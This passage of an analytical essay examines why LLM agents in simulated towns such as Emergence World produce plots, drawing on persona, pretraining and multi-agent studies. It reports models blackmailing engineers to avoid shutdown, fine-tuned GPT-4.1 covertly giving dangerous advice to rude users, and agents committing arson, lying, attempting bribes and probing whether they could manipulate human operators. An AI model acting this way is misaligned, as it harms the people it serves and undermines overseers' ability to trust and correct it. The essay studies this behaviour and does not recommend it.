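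The actions the models favoured often correlated with failure. In the disease game, sessions with more talking succeeded less often in two of the three models, with a correlation of −0.29 for GPT-4o. Testing in the mansion also correlated with failure in two models. Only reading in the computer game correlated with success, at about +0.34. A player trying to solve the case would presumably do less of what doesn't help. But these are correlations, and a player may talk more because he is already lost. Each prompt also started almost afresh, so the models had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

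It isn't obvious that the models were following a story. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining text, in which medicine goes with consultation, computing with manuals and crime with forensics, but they didn't examine any training data, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits after the fact. These associations look like ideas about how people in certain jobs work, which a model could learn from job descriptions. The mansion case is slightly awkward for the story explanation, because a reader of country-house mysteries would expect the detective to interview everyone in the drawing room, and the models stood out for running tests instead.

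Before running the fourth game, an investigation in a restaurant kitchen, the researchers predicted that it would have more talk than the average of the other three, because texts about cooking involve a lot of cooperation. The prediction held, though the difference was modest. Talk made up 21.3% of acts, against an average of 17.7% in the other games.

In another check, the researchers replaced the names of the acts with codes, so that "talk" became "ACTION_BETA". If the models had only been matching the word "talk" to a medical setting, their preference for talk should have weakened. In the disease game it grew, from 31.0% of acts to 51.8%. The other games showed no statistically clear change, which is unsurprising with only seven sessions each. Direct instructions changed the models' choices more effectively than renaming the acts did. When the prompt required at least 60% of acts to be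 of one kind, the models usually did more of that kind, but the size of the increase varied from game to game.

Personas still mattered within a single game, where they accounted for up to 64% of the variation in some behaviours and success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But their effects did not carry over between games. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them in another 10.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

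Emergence World fits this picture, since Flora and Mira behaved very differently from neighbours who shared their setting. If Wang and colleagues are right, moving Flora into a hospital drama might change her behaviour more than giving her a mild persona would in that study's games.

The personas that carried over between games were those whose descriptions named an act. The persona that "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" talked more than average in every game. The researchers then rewrote it to value "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which means much the same thing but doesn't plainly name the act of talking. Consistency, measured as the average correlation between a persona's behaviour in different games after subtracting what was typical of each game, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. Emergence World's prompts name many acts, so they should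 strongly influence what its residents do.

The main limit of Wang and colleagues' experiment as evidence about plots is that they measured the mix of acts in a session but not their order. A player can talk a great deal about a disease without going through a rise, a setback and a recovery, and clearing the prompt between stages would have made such an arc hard to build. The experiment does show that the kind of story around a task changes what agents do in it. The same design, which holds the choices fixed and changes only the story, could be used to test whole plots.

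### Adding stories to the training

Changing a prompt shows that stories affect how a model acts, but not where the tendency came from. Changing the training text and seeing whether the model's conduct changes is a more direct test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on four versions of pretraining text: ordinary text, the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two versions with about 1% added documents. The added documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other. They included news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

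The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between two acts, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
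|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that spread to new situations, while the bad ones had a small effect that didn't. This may be because ordinary text already contains so many examples of treacherous machines that a few million more add little, which would also explain why filtering helped. Even after identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, the model trained with the good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

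Tice and colleagues mixed fiction with research papers and news, so their result can't be attributed to stories in particular. Their models also only chose between two answers. Anthropic has made a stronger claim about stories. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that in 2025 tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, much of it science fiction. The company generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its reasons. The stories didn't cover blackmail or the other test situations, but Anthropic found that training on such stories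 reduced the bad behaviour.

The residents of simulated towns are human, though, as are most characters in stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether human characters can also affect a model's conduct. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. In the other 5,900, everyone is polite and the advice is good.

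Afterwards, the researchers had another model talk with GPT-4.1 about subjects that weren't in the stories. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 first gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. It sabotaged the user in this way in 16% of the conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on polite stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The model had therefore carried a small piece of plot, an insult followed by covert revenge, from fiction into its own behaviour.

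Preferences in stories also affected a model's choices, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice on spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. After these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16% of the time. It did so 43% of the time after neutral stories, and 66% after stories in which the helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

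A model was more likely to pick up the habits of characters who resembled it. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones and gave each type a meaningless habit. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary conversation, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of cases and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When it was prompted to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. Swapping the bees and the crows did not change the pattern.

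This supports the story explanation where it most needs support. A persona in a town seems able to elicit behaviour that the model learned from similar people in stories, including behaviour the persona doesn't mention. If Flora resembles the schemers in the training text, she may act as they do when somebody crosses them. *Story Imprinting* also cites Grosse and colleagues (2023), who looked for the pretraining documents that most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of them was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

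The stories in *Story Imprinting* were at most about 1,000 words long and had no clear plot, so the experiments taught the models reactions and tastes but not plot arcs. The experiments did not compare biographies with fiction. Transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories into text resembling pretraining data and trained a model that had not been post-trained, so novels and Reddit posts in an ordinary training run may affect a model less than the 16% suggests.

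## What happens when the model is changed and the town is not

If the stories in a model's training affect how it acts, different models should produce different plots in the same town. If memory and planning mostly determine the plot, swapping the model should change the dialogue but leave the plot roughly the same. Akkil and colleagues swapped the model in Emergence World, the town where Flora and Mira set their fires, though they were studying the safety of long-running systems.

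Five copies of the town ran for 15 days, each with ten residents. In four copies, a single model wrote every resident: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed town, Claude and GPT-5-mini wrote two residents each, and Grok and Gemini wrote three each. All five had the same map, personas, memory systems, laws and tools. Each resident started with three credits, no memories, and no friends or enemies.

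Residents constantly lose energy and must recharge to stay alive. Recharging costs credits, which they earn by presenting their achievements to neighbours, who vote on the grants. Residents can also pass laws or remove one another with 70% of the vote.

| Model writing the residents | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
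| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | the most of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | none | 0 |

Residents of the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In the Grok town, a resident called Blackbox punched another called Anchor within hours of the start, Anchor punched back, and by the end of the day five residents had broken the law. Gemini's residents held long philosophical conversations and repeatedly burned things down.

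GPT-5-mini's town hardly had a plot. Its residents declared one of a possible 90 relationships, while Gemini's declared 43, and they published 12 posts, compared with Gemini's 281. Nobody voted on the proposals that came up. The residents had the same memory stores, calendars and to-do lists as those in the other towns, so these tools can't be enough to produce a plot.

A defender of the engineering explanation could answer that GPT-5-mini barely used the tools. The program records events automatically, but residents have to call a tool to write a diary entry or label a friendship, so a model that seldom does so leaves a thin record. That is fair, but it makes the plot depend on the model again. The experiment also doesn't show that Gemini's residents could have kept up a two-week feud without stored memories. Testing that would require removing the memory from a running town, which Park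 and colleagues avoided doing in Smallville.

### Counting the crimes

Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes in the mixed town in a post on the company's website, but the crimes their paper attributes to individual residents add up to 237. They don't explain the gap in either place. The post doesn't define a crime, and the paper counts punches, thefts and arsons but not failed attempts, so the larger figure may include failed attempts or milder acts such as intimidation. The paper also gives a total of 600, but that comes from a language model that classified every logged action and flagged lies, attempts and diary entries mentioning a crime.

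The smaller count also has problems. It includes at least one act of intimidation, which the definition excludes, and it attributes 28 arsons to Flora, whereas the paper's account of her campaign gives 56. A twofold error wouldn't undermine the contrast between Claude's zero and Gemini's 683, but it is a good reason to ignore the smaller differences.

The totals also depend on how long a town lasted, not only on how violent it was. Gemini's town had 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's had 183 in about four. Both averaged roughly 46 a day, although all of Gemini's residents survived and all of Grok's died.

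Residents die when their energy runs out or when their neighbours vote to remove them. Grok's town held few votes, so presumably most of its residents ran out of energy. Theft may have contributed, because a thief takes up to ten credits at once. But Grok's Mira held about 15 credits while she told everyone her energy was at zero and begged for one credit, and she never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but it could also be incompetence. Her behaviour is odd for someone trying to stay alive, though a reader would recognise the scene. It isn't clear that violence caused most of the deaths, even though the town's history, from the first punch to extinction four days later, looks like a tragedy about violence.

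### Flora under three models

Flora's persona has her design incentives, track who is stagnating and push for taxes, bounties and penalties, so that "doing nothing is expensive". With Claude as the model, she proposed the tax on inaction, which got six votes and became law. With Grok, she told Anchor that "tax evaders pay first" and stole his credits five minutes later. With Gemini, in the mixed town, she burned buildings.

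Anchor changes in a similar way. His persona asks for productive conflict and treats complacency as the enemy. Claude's Anchor proposed the rule about testable research claims, while Grok's Anchor announced as he hit Blackbox that he would "punch the complacency out". The persona seems to have determined what these characters cared about, and the model whether they pursued it as legislators or as gangsters. These are only a few excerpts that Akkil and colleagues chose as examples, but they fit the story explanation well, since the same opening can belong to several kinds of story and each model continued a different one.

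Kade, a risk researcher whose job is to take gambles that other residents avoid, broke the law in 3.6% of actions in the all-Grok town and in 0.07% in the mixed town, where Claude wrote the character. Kade's neighbours therefore changed along with the model. A cleaner experiment would swap the model behind Kade alone and leave the other nine residents as they were.

The model wasn't quite the sole experimental variable, though Akkil and colleagues call it that. Each resident's prompt also named the model it ran on. On the story view this name is a cue like any other, because a model's training text may well include opinions about how Grok behaves. It would be easy to test this by telling a Claude resident that it runs on Grok. The towns also used each company's default settings for randomness and how much text the model can take in, and the Grok variant was one that answers without reasoning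 first.

Even with those details fixed, the models would differ in much more than the stories they have learned. They also differ in ability, which may be why GPT-5-mini's residents starved, and in safety training, which could by itself explain the contrast between Claude and Grok. If post-training has made a model very unwilling to write arson, its Flora has to punish inaction some other way, and a tax is the obvious choice. The Claude town wasn't especially honest, though. Its residents made 18 verified false claims to be out of credits, more than in any other town, although a claim sent to five neighbours counted five times.

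In Hamilton and Mimno's work on lighthouse keepers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told much the same stories, yet models from those companies ran towns with almost nothing in common. This is also awkward for the story explanation, because pretraining text probably overlaps a lot between companies, so a shared stock of plots can't easily explain why the towns diverged. The divergence more likely comes from post-training and ability, or from the way a detailed persona and a list of tools bring out behavior that a bare request for a story doesn't.

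Luck is another possible explanation. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general course of each town stayed the same, but their figures come from one run per town, which they chose as representative. They also say they didn't design the study to rank the models, but Angelo (2026) presented the results as a ranking, with Claude as the safest, in the Fortune report *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*.

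There is some reason to think luck played only a small part. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested nine models on standard economic games, with 30 runs per model, and found almost no variation between runs of the same model. The models differed from one another so consistently that the paper rejects treating a result from one model as evidence about language-model agents in general. Still, chance events have much less time to accumulate in a short game than over 15 days in a town.

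### What the neighbours do

The mixed town shows that a resident's behaviour depends partly on which models write the other residents. Grok's residents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%.

The feud mechanism predicts this drop. In the Grok town, Grok wrote both the punch and the reply, so its prompts kept filling with fights. In the mixed town, another model often wrote the reply, and if that model's character didn't hit back, Grok's next prompt described a quieter town. A person with real goals might also calm down among calmer neighbours, so the drop doesn't favour the story explanation over the goal explanation.

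Some of the difference may come from which residents Grok wrote. In the mixed town it wrote only Blackbox and two residents with technical jobs, while in its own town it also wrote Flora and Anchor, who were both in trouble within 90 minutes. Comparing the same three residents in both towns would test this.

Akkil and colleagues also note that crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Their post reports that seven of the ten residents had died, which explains the levelling off more simply than their suggestion that the residents may have developed some restraint.

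Kade is Akkil and colleagues' main example of an agent picking up bad norms. In the Claude town, Kade committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and on the tenth day Kade threatened her and stole from her twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues describe this as drift towards the norms of a more violent population, but nobody in the Claude town ever burned down Kade's home, so we don't know how Kade would have responded there.

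A town written by one model can easily hide such reactions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some points and the other accepts or refuses. In one version, only an offer between 30 and 40 points could distinguish a player who worked out its own interest from one who repeated a memorised threshold. Because the same model played both sides in the original design, seven of the nine models never received such an offer.

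### Changing the rules and keeping the model

Other experiments held the model fixed and changed the program. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) uses a method from experimental economics, in which the experimenter fixes traders' preferences through their payoffs and varies only the rules of exchange. With the same models and payoffs, changing the rules shifted the results about as much as large differences between model families did.

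*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varied both the memory and the model in a simulated echo chamber, where agents talk about an issue and drift apart. Replacing an elaborate memory that used summaries and long-term consolidation with a simple one weakened the echo chamber but didn't eliminate it. Final polarisation fell from 2.99 to 2.64, and an index of local sorting fell from 0.411 to 0.193. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a small Qwen model also changed the pattern.

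*SocioVerse2* (2026) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B and found that the structure of the task explained more of the variation than the choice of model. One of its tasks is Schelling's model of segregation, where households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. When language-model households were given only the neighbourhood statistics that the usual formula uses, they followed the same course as the formula and were all satisfied by step 12. When the prompts described the neighbourhood in words and gave each household a degree of patience and a cost of moving, the households took until step 18 to be satisfied and ended up just as segregated.

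These results are compatible with Emergence World's. A household on Schelling's grid can only stay or move, and the grid determines where that leads, so a model's habits can make little difference. Flora, by contrast, has over 120 tools and a vague ambition. The more a program leaves open, the more the model can determine the plot, and the towns that produce romances and arson leave a great deal open. Even there the program sets limits, since no resident of Emergence World could have burned a library without a tool for arson.

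### One writer or two

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) kept the model and the characters fixed and varied how many writers a conversation had. They used 90 social situations, such as a patio sale where the seller wants $100 for an antique chair and the buyer hopes to pay $80. Each character had a profile, secrets and a private goal.

In the "script" version, one model received all the information about both characters and wrote the whole conversation in a single output. In the "agents" version, two copies of the same model took turns, each given only its own character's secrets and goal. The "mindreaders" version also used two copies but gave each one the other character's private information. Zhou and colleagues ran 450 conversations per version with each of GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, and used GPT-4 to score how well the characters achieved their goals.

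Characters with a single writer did much better. When they haggled, they reached a deal in 94% of conversations, against 30% for separate agents, who tended to walk away when a sale looked unlikely. In another task, two strangers at a party each had a list of friends and had to find out whether they had one in common. With a single writer, one of them named the right person 13% of the way through the conversation on average, against 39% for separate agents. People who compared the dialogues found the single writer's more natural, while the separate agents were wordy and repeated themselves.

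This weakens the story explanation's prediction that two characters written by the same model will fall into the same story without agreeing on it. Zhou and colleagues' separate agents also ran on the same model, but they failed to agree on the price of a chair 70% of the time. Similarly, in Emergence World, ten copies of Gemini voted against a fair share of one another's proposals, though ten copies of Claude approved nearly everything.

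The mindreaders help explain why a single writer does better. At the party they did about as well as the single writer, so the separate agents had mainly lacked information. In the haggling they did clearly worse, even though they knew each other's target prices, so knowledge can't explain the whole difference there. A likely reason for the rest is that someone writing a whole scene about a patio sale writes towards the sale, and makes the characters give way to reach it even when that goes against their own goals. A buyer who leaves because the price is too high serves his own goal better than one who always buys the chair.

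However, the prompts differed in more than the number of writers. The separate agents were given reasons for leaving, including boredom and lost patience, while the single writer was asked for a script. Both models are also old. The 94% is only the share of conversations that ended in a sale, which is a poor measure of coherence because a story in which nobody buys the chair can also be coherent.

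Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 conversations by a single writer and had it play separate agents again. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose to 93%, and the dialogue became as natural as the scripts. It barely improved at the party, because it had learned to ask about a particular friend straight away, which works only if the writer has seen both friend lists. So a model can learn from finished scenes that a negotiation ends in a sale, and carry that into situations where it plays only one side. This is probably a concern for people who train chatbots on invented dialogues. For simulated towns, it is a small demonstration that agents can learn habits from how stories end.

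*Resonant Minds* (2026), a later study, made much the same comparison. A single writer with full information still led on goal completion and fluency, but it gave away the characters' secrets. The paper's own system keeps the information private and has each agent reason about what the other is thinking. It beat both the single writer and ordinary separate agents on believability. The reported spread comes from judging the same dialogues repeatedly, not from generating new ones, so small gaps between the systems may not mean much.

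In Emergence World each resident acts from its own prompt, so no single call wrote both sides of the quarrel between Flora and Kade. This is less clear for Smallville. Park and colleagues' paper describes a program that alternates between the two characters' prompts, but Zhou and colleagues concluded from the published code that its initial version wrote both sides of a conversation in a single call. In the excerpt they reproduce, that call is switched off and a newer function replaces it. If the older version wrote any of Isabella's invitations, one call wrote both the invitation and the answer, and in such scenes people tend to say yes. That might be why several guests sounded keen but never put the party in their plans, which the program wrote separately.

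## Whether the events have the shape of a story, and who gives it to them

The evidence so far mostly concerns how a plot got into a town's log. According to the observer's explanation, the log holds thousands of loosely connected acts, and a plot appears when somebody retells the few that fit together. If that is right, there is much less for story priors, memory and goals to explain.

### Reading intentions into shapes

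In a classic study, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They then asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film in purely geometric terms. The others described living beings, usually people, and many told a connected story, typically with the large triangle as a bully.

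Another group saw the film backwards. They also mostly saw the shapes as people, but their stories varied more, which suggests that the story came partly from the film. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes in a way that suggests a fight and a chase. Viewers who saw the movements in the intended order tended to agree on what had happened, though they supplied the anger and fear themselves.

Readers of a simulated town have much more to go on than triangles, since the characters have names and keep diaries. Emergence World also has its own narrator, the News Reporter Agent, which Akkil and colleagues describe as a language model that goes through each day's events and conversations and writes a newspaper from the noteworthy ones. This program was already picking out the conflicts before any journalist looked at the town.

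A reader who searches a large log is likely to find a plot that arose by chance. In five towns of ten residents, there are 225 pairs of residents who live in the same town. Suppose a pair counts as having a plot if the two become close, commit crimes together and fall out. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each of these events happens to any given pair with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that a given pair has all three is only 0.008, but the chance that at least one of the 225 pairs does is 1 − 0.992²²⁵, or 84%.

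Longer plots are less likely to turn up by luck. If the reader also requires one of the two to leave the town for good and send a farewell, each with the same probability, the chance falls to 7%. It rises to about 51% if any of ten plots of that length would have satisfied the reader. So how far selection can explain a plot depends on how many other plots the reader would have accepted. Someone who reads the log afterwards has no fixed list of acceptable plots.

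In *Expressive Processing* (2009), the digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin describes three ways a program's surface can relate to its workings. In the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions, users assume that much more is going on inside a program than there is. In the Tale-Spin effect, a program's elaborate workings hardly show on the surface. In the SimCity effect, people learn how a system works by playing with it, as players of the city-building game do.

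Tale-Spin, a story program that James Meehan wrote in the 1970s, is a useful comparison for the towns because its characters had goals by construction. The program gave a character a need such as hunger, worked out a plan to satisfy it, and printed the result in a few flat sentences. In one failed story, a hungry bear asks a bird where he can find honey. The bird mentions a beehive in an oak tree, but the program had no link between beehives and honey, so the bear threatens to hit the bird unless he says where there is some honey. The bear had a goal, but a reader would struggle to find much of a plot, so goals alone don't guarantee coherent stories.

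In towns run by language models, characters write fluent diaries that explain their motives, so readers are more exposed to the Eliza effect. Interfering with the town could correct the impression, as it does for players of SimCity, but people who read about Mira and Flora in a newspaper could not interfere.

### Mira and Flora

In the program, the romance between Mira and Flora began with a label each chose for the other. A resident of Emergence World declares a relationship by calling a tool with another resident's name and one of 20 labels, including rival, best friend and romantic partner. ThePrint reports that the two labelled each other romantic partners and that they "fell in love". From then on, the program could list each of them in the other's prompt under close bonds, with the level of trust, the tone and the reason for the label.

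The fires came next, and ThePrint names the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower as the sites. If the episode took place in the mixed town, where models from four companies each wrote some of the residents, the paper's table by character lists 28 arsons for Flora and 25 for Mira. Mira's 102 crimes were 3.1% of her actions in the same table, so she acted about 3,300 times, and about 97% of her actions were not crimes.

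Mira then ended the relationship, and the town voted on removing her under a measure called the Agent Removal Act. According to Akkil and colleagues' post on the company's website, she cast the deciding vote herself. Nearly every retelling presents this as suicide, which leaves out the other voters. The town's constitution requires 70% of all residents to vote in favour. With ten voters, that meant seven votes, so six others had to vote for her removal for Mira's vote to be decisive. ThePrint quotes a statement that the residents drafted the act because the pair's behaviour worried them. On those facts, a reader could just as easily describe the episode as the trial and banishment of an arsonist who accepted the verdict.

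Mira's last message to Flora, "See you in the permanent archive", reads like the closing line of a tragedy. But the town has an archive where residents can publish and search records, so the line may also refer literally to the place where Mira's writings would stay.

The retellings differ on where this happened. A newsletter on AI governance sets it in the town where Gemini wrote every character. *this ai society collapsed in 4 days*, an article on the site Stork.AI, sets it in the mixed town and wrongly makes Mira a Claude character. Claude wrote only Kade and Lovely there, and in the all-Claude town nobody died or committed a crime. ThePrint says Gemini wrote both women, which is true of both the all-Gemini town and the mixed one.

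The episode fits the mixed town better, because all ten residents of the Gemini town were alive at the end, and Mira would not have been if her removal took effect. But the published figures cover only one of several runs per town, so the episode could come from another run of the Gemini town. The post doesn't name the town, and the paper mentions neither the romance nor the removal.

Mira was removed in the mixed town, where Gemini wrote Mira, Flora and Anchor, and other models wrote the remaining seven residents. If all ten were still voting, at least four of the votes to remove her came from characters written by other companies' models. In that case, models that had no part in the plot's beginning helped write its ending. This is hard to explain as one model finishing its own story, though models trained on similar novels might write similar endings for arsonists.

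### What the tellers chose

Akkil and colleagues use Mira to illustrate two of the five lessons they draw from the towns. One is her removal, which they call a milestone for research with many agents. The other is that she began to experiment on the human operators, testing whether posts on the town billboard could change their beliefs. Akkil and colleagues present this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that they hadn't programmed. But her persona has her run social experiments and spread "strategic information", and every resident's prompt includes a promise of secrets to uncover in the town "and beyond". A behaviour analyst with those instructions could easily start experimenting on the people watching.

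Their paper gives a different plot for the same pair, in which Flora is the arsonist whose fires provoke Kade, the peaceful Claude character, into threats and theft. It counts Mira's crimes in the mixed town but doesn't narrate any of them. Both plots are presumably in the log, and which one a reader gets depends on whether the writer is describing models corrupting one another or an agent ending its own existence.

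A third plot from the mixed town has attracted less attention. On the twelfth day Lovely, the other Claude character, published a statistical article that used 2,110 logged tool calls to relate the residents' aggression to their scientific output. The article gave probabilities for four predictions, to be scored later, and cited four earlier papers written in the town, one of them by Kade. Lovely also placed 47 bricks in a five-column monument to the residents who had died. These events connect across days at least as well as the romance does, and they are documented in published artefacts, but they are less suited to headlines. A list of the project's press coverage includes "The AI Experiment That Ended With Death" and a BBC News Brasil title that begins, in translation, with arson, theft and love.

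The retellings agree much more about Mira's vote than about her reason for it. ThePrint says she was sad. The newsletter calls the vote an act of remorse, and Stork.AI's article says she despaired at a society she couldn't repair. Modernity.news' *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh\*t* (2026) says she had hallucinated a new rule, apparently building on a Channel 4 News post that breaks off just as it gets to the rule. *The World that deleted itself*, a Substack essay, criticises other coverage for words such as "collapse", which assume a definition of a working society, but it also supplies its own deliberation, in which the agent weighs up a failing society and takes the only exit.

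This is roughly what Heider and Simmel's viewers did when they watched the triangles move and filled in the motives. Mira's diary explains the vote as the last act that "preserves coherence", but a model asked to write a diary entry about such a vote will always produce some reason. The program also requires each resident to end every turn by choosing two or three words for its emotional state, such as "quietly content". So if the log records that Mira was sad, it also records a mood for her on every uneventful afternoon.

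The journalists' retellings were difficult to check when they were written in May 2026. In June, Akkil and colleagues' project page had replays of the five towns but still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". The OECD's monitor of AI incidents nonetheless has an entry on the episode, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026). Its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, lists "self-deletion" among the agents' harmful behaviours.

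### Four readings of one episode

The observer's explanation accounts well for the motives and the choice of episode, but not for the concentration of the crimes. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count for the mixed town. Retelling the events didn't produce that concentration, so something made these two characters behave differently from their neighbours.

A story prior explains the order of events and the farewell, since lovers who turn to crime and then part are a familiar story. The number of fires is harder to explain. A novelist needs the library to burn only once, but Flora burned it twice. In Akkil and colleagues' account of her campaign, she set fire to three buildings on the fourth day and twelve on the twelfth day. This looks more like a growing habit than a story arc, and the press turned it back into an arc by naming three buildings.

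According to the memory-and-planning explanation, the program kept the romance going by storing its label and putting it back into the prompts. The program also made the ending possible, because without a removal procedure and a system agent to carry out whatever passes, Mira could at most have written about leaving or stopped recharging her energy.

The ending is the hardest part to explain by goals. The prompt gives every resident the ultimate aim to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and Mira's own aim was to predict and steer the other residents. Her removal defeats both aims. However, residents can write core beliefs into a part of the prompt that, according to its heading, overrides everything else. If Mira had written there that she must stay coherent, the vote could have served a goal that outranked staying alive. The log would show whether she wrote this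 before the vote or only explained herself that way afterwards.

The fires fit goals a little better than they seem to. A burning building keeps everyone out for four hours, and residents can vote only at the town hall, so burning it is a way to stop a vote. If the fires there tended to come just before votes that Flora or Mira expected to lose, that would be good evidence of a purpose, though a reader who had already classed the arson as despair could easily miss it. If they came at random times, the purpose would be something the reader had added. None of the accounts includes a comparison of the fires' timing with the votes.

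### Offers and completed deals

Akkil and colleagues checked more systematically whether what agents said matched what they did, in work that began as a search for lies. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag those that looked like deliberate deception. Then they compared each flagged action with the records of credits, votes and other actions.

| Town | Confirmed as deception | No record to check against | False alarm | All flags |
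|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 announced experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The records confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. The 11 experiments were false claims that Claude's residents spread to see how their neighbours would respond, and Akkil and colleagues left open whether these count. One false alarm was a complaint that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, which the model flagged as a fabrication although it was true. The model had seen only fragments of the log and mistook an honest witness for a liar, so machine observers can get the plot wrong too.

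Akkil and colleagues then looked for three other kinds of misconduct: buying votes, paying someone to harm a third resident, and spreading false claims about the state of the town. In the Grok town alone, they found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, they could verify two vote trades and no completed bribe. Either the promised money never arrived, or the recipient voted the other way or gave it back.

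Even the two trades are doubtful. In the only one that both sides kept, Grok's Flora and Genome each voted for the other's proposal as promised, but no credits changed hands. In the other, a resident of the mixed town returned a payment and declared publicly that "the Signal is not for sale". Akkil and colleagues define a bought vote as an offer, a payment and the matching vote, and neither trade seems to meet that definition.

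The lack of completed deals is weak evidence that the characters talked like schemers without wanting what schemers want. Someone who really needed a vote would pay for it once it was cast, or at least try a higher price, but a deal also depends on the other party. If Blackbox offers a credit for a vote and the neighbour ignores it, we learn little about Blackbox. Grok's residents were also short of credits, and the whole town died within about four days, after very few votes. To judge the characters' motives, we would need to know what each one did after a refusal, but the published audit gives only totals and a few examples.

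The same models that almost never completed a bribe completed hundreds of thefts, punches and arsons. A punch takes one tool call by one character, while a bought vote takes an offer, an answer, a vote at the town hall and a payment, made by two characters in different prompts over hours or days. In Smallville, some guests likewise said they were interested in the party and then never put it into their plans. The characters seem to handle single scenes well but follow through poorly, which suggests that any goals they have don't last long without help from the program.

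This also fits poorly with the strong story claim. In fiction, an offered bribe matters later, because somebody takes it and regrets it or refuses it and suffers. A writer with a good grasp of plot would not introduce 25 bribes and forget nearly all of them. The result is still consistent with a weaker claim, that the model has each character say what such a character would say at that moment. This resembles the preference for style over events that Jung and colleagues found when models chose the elements of a story.

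Lux is the clearest case of talk that continued without any basis in fact. After the mixed town lost several residents, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new one, called Lux v1.07, the Metabolic Auditor. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. Over several days, the others still adopted a welcome protocol and a law to restore the town's founding history, and Kade and Lovely published a letter telling Lux "Your Arrival Changes Everything".

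A person who wanted a new neighbour would probably have noticed that nobody had moved in, and asked about it. The residents had some excuse, since the record showed that the proposal had gone through. But they kept preparing for days as if in a story about an arrival, though nobody came. The story prior best explains this, and the plot it produced was coherent as text but didn't match what happened in the simulation.

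### What it takes to get a story on purpose

People who want stories from simulations add a component to shape the story, which they would not need if models had a strong tendency to turn any group of characters into a plot. *StoryBox* (2025) lets characters act in a simulated town, then has a separate storyteller arrange the events into a long narrative. *BookWorld* (2025), which turns the casts of novels into agents, includes a "world agent" that manages the setting and the scenes. In Liu and colleagues' Pompeii household, the dinner moved forward because the designers had written milestones for it.

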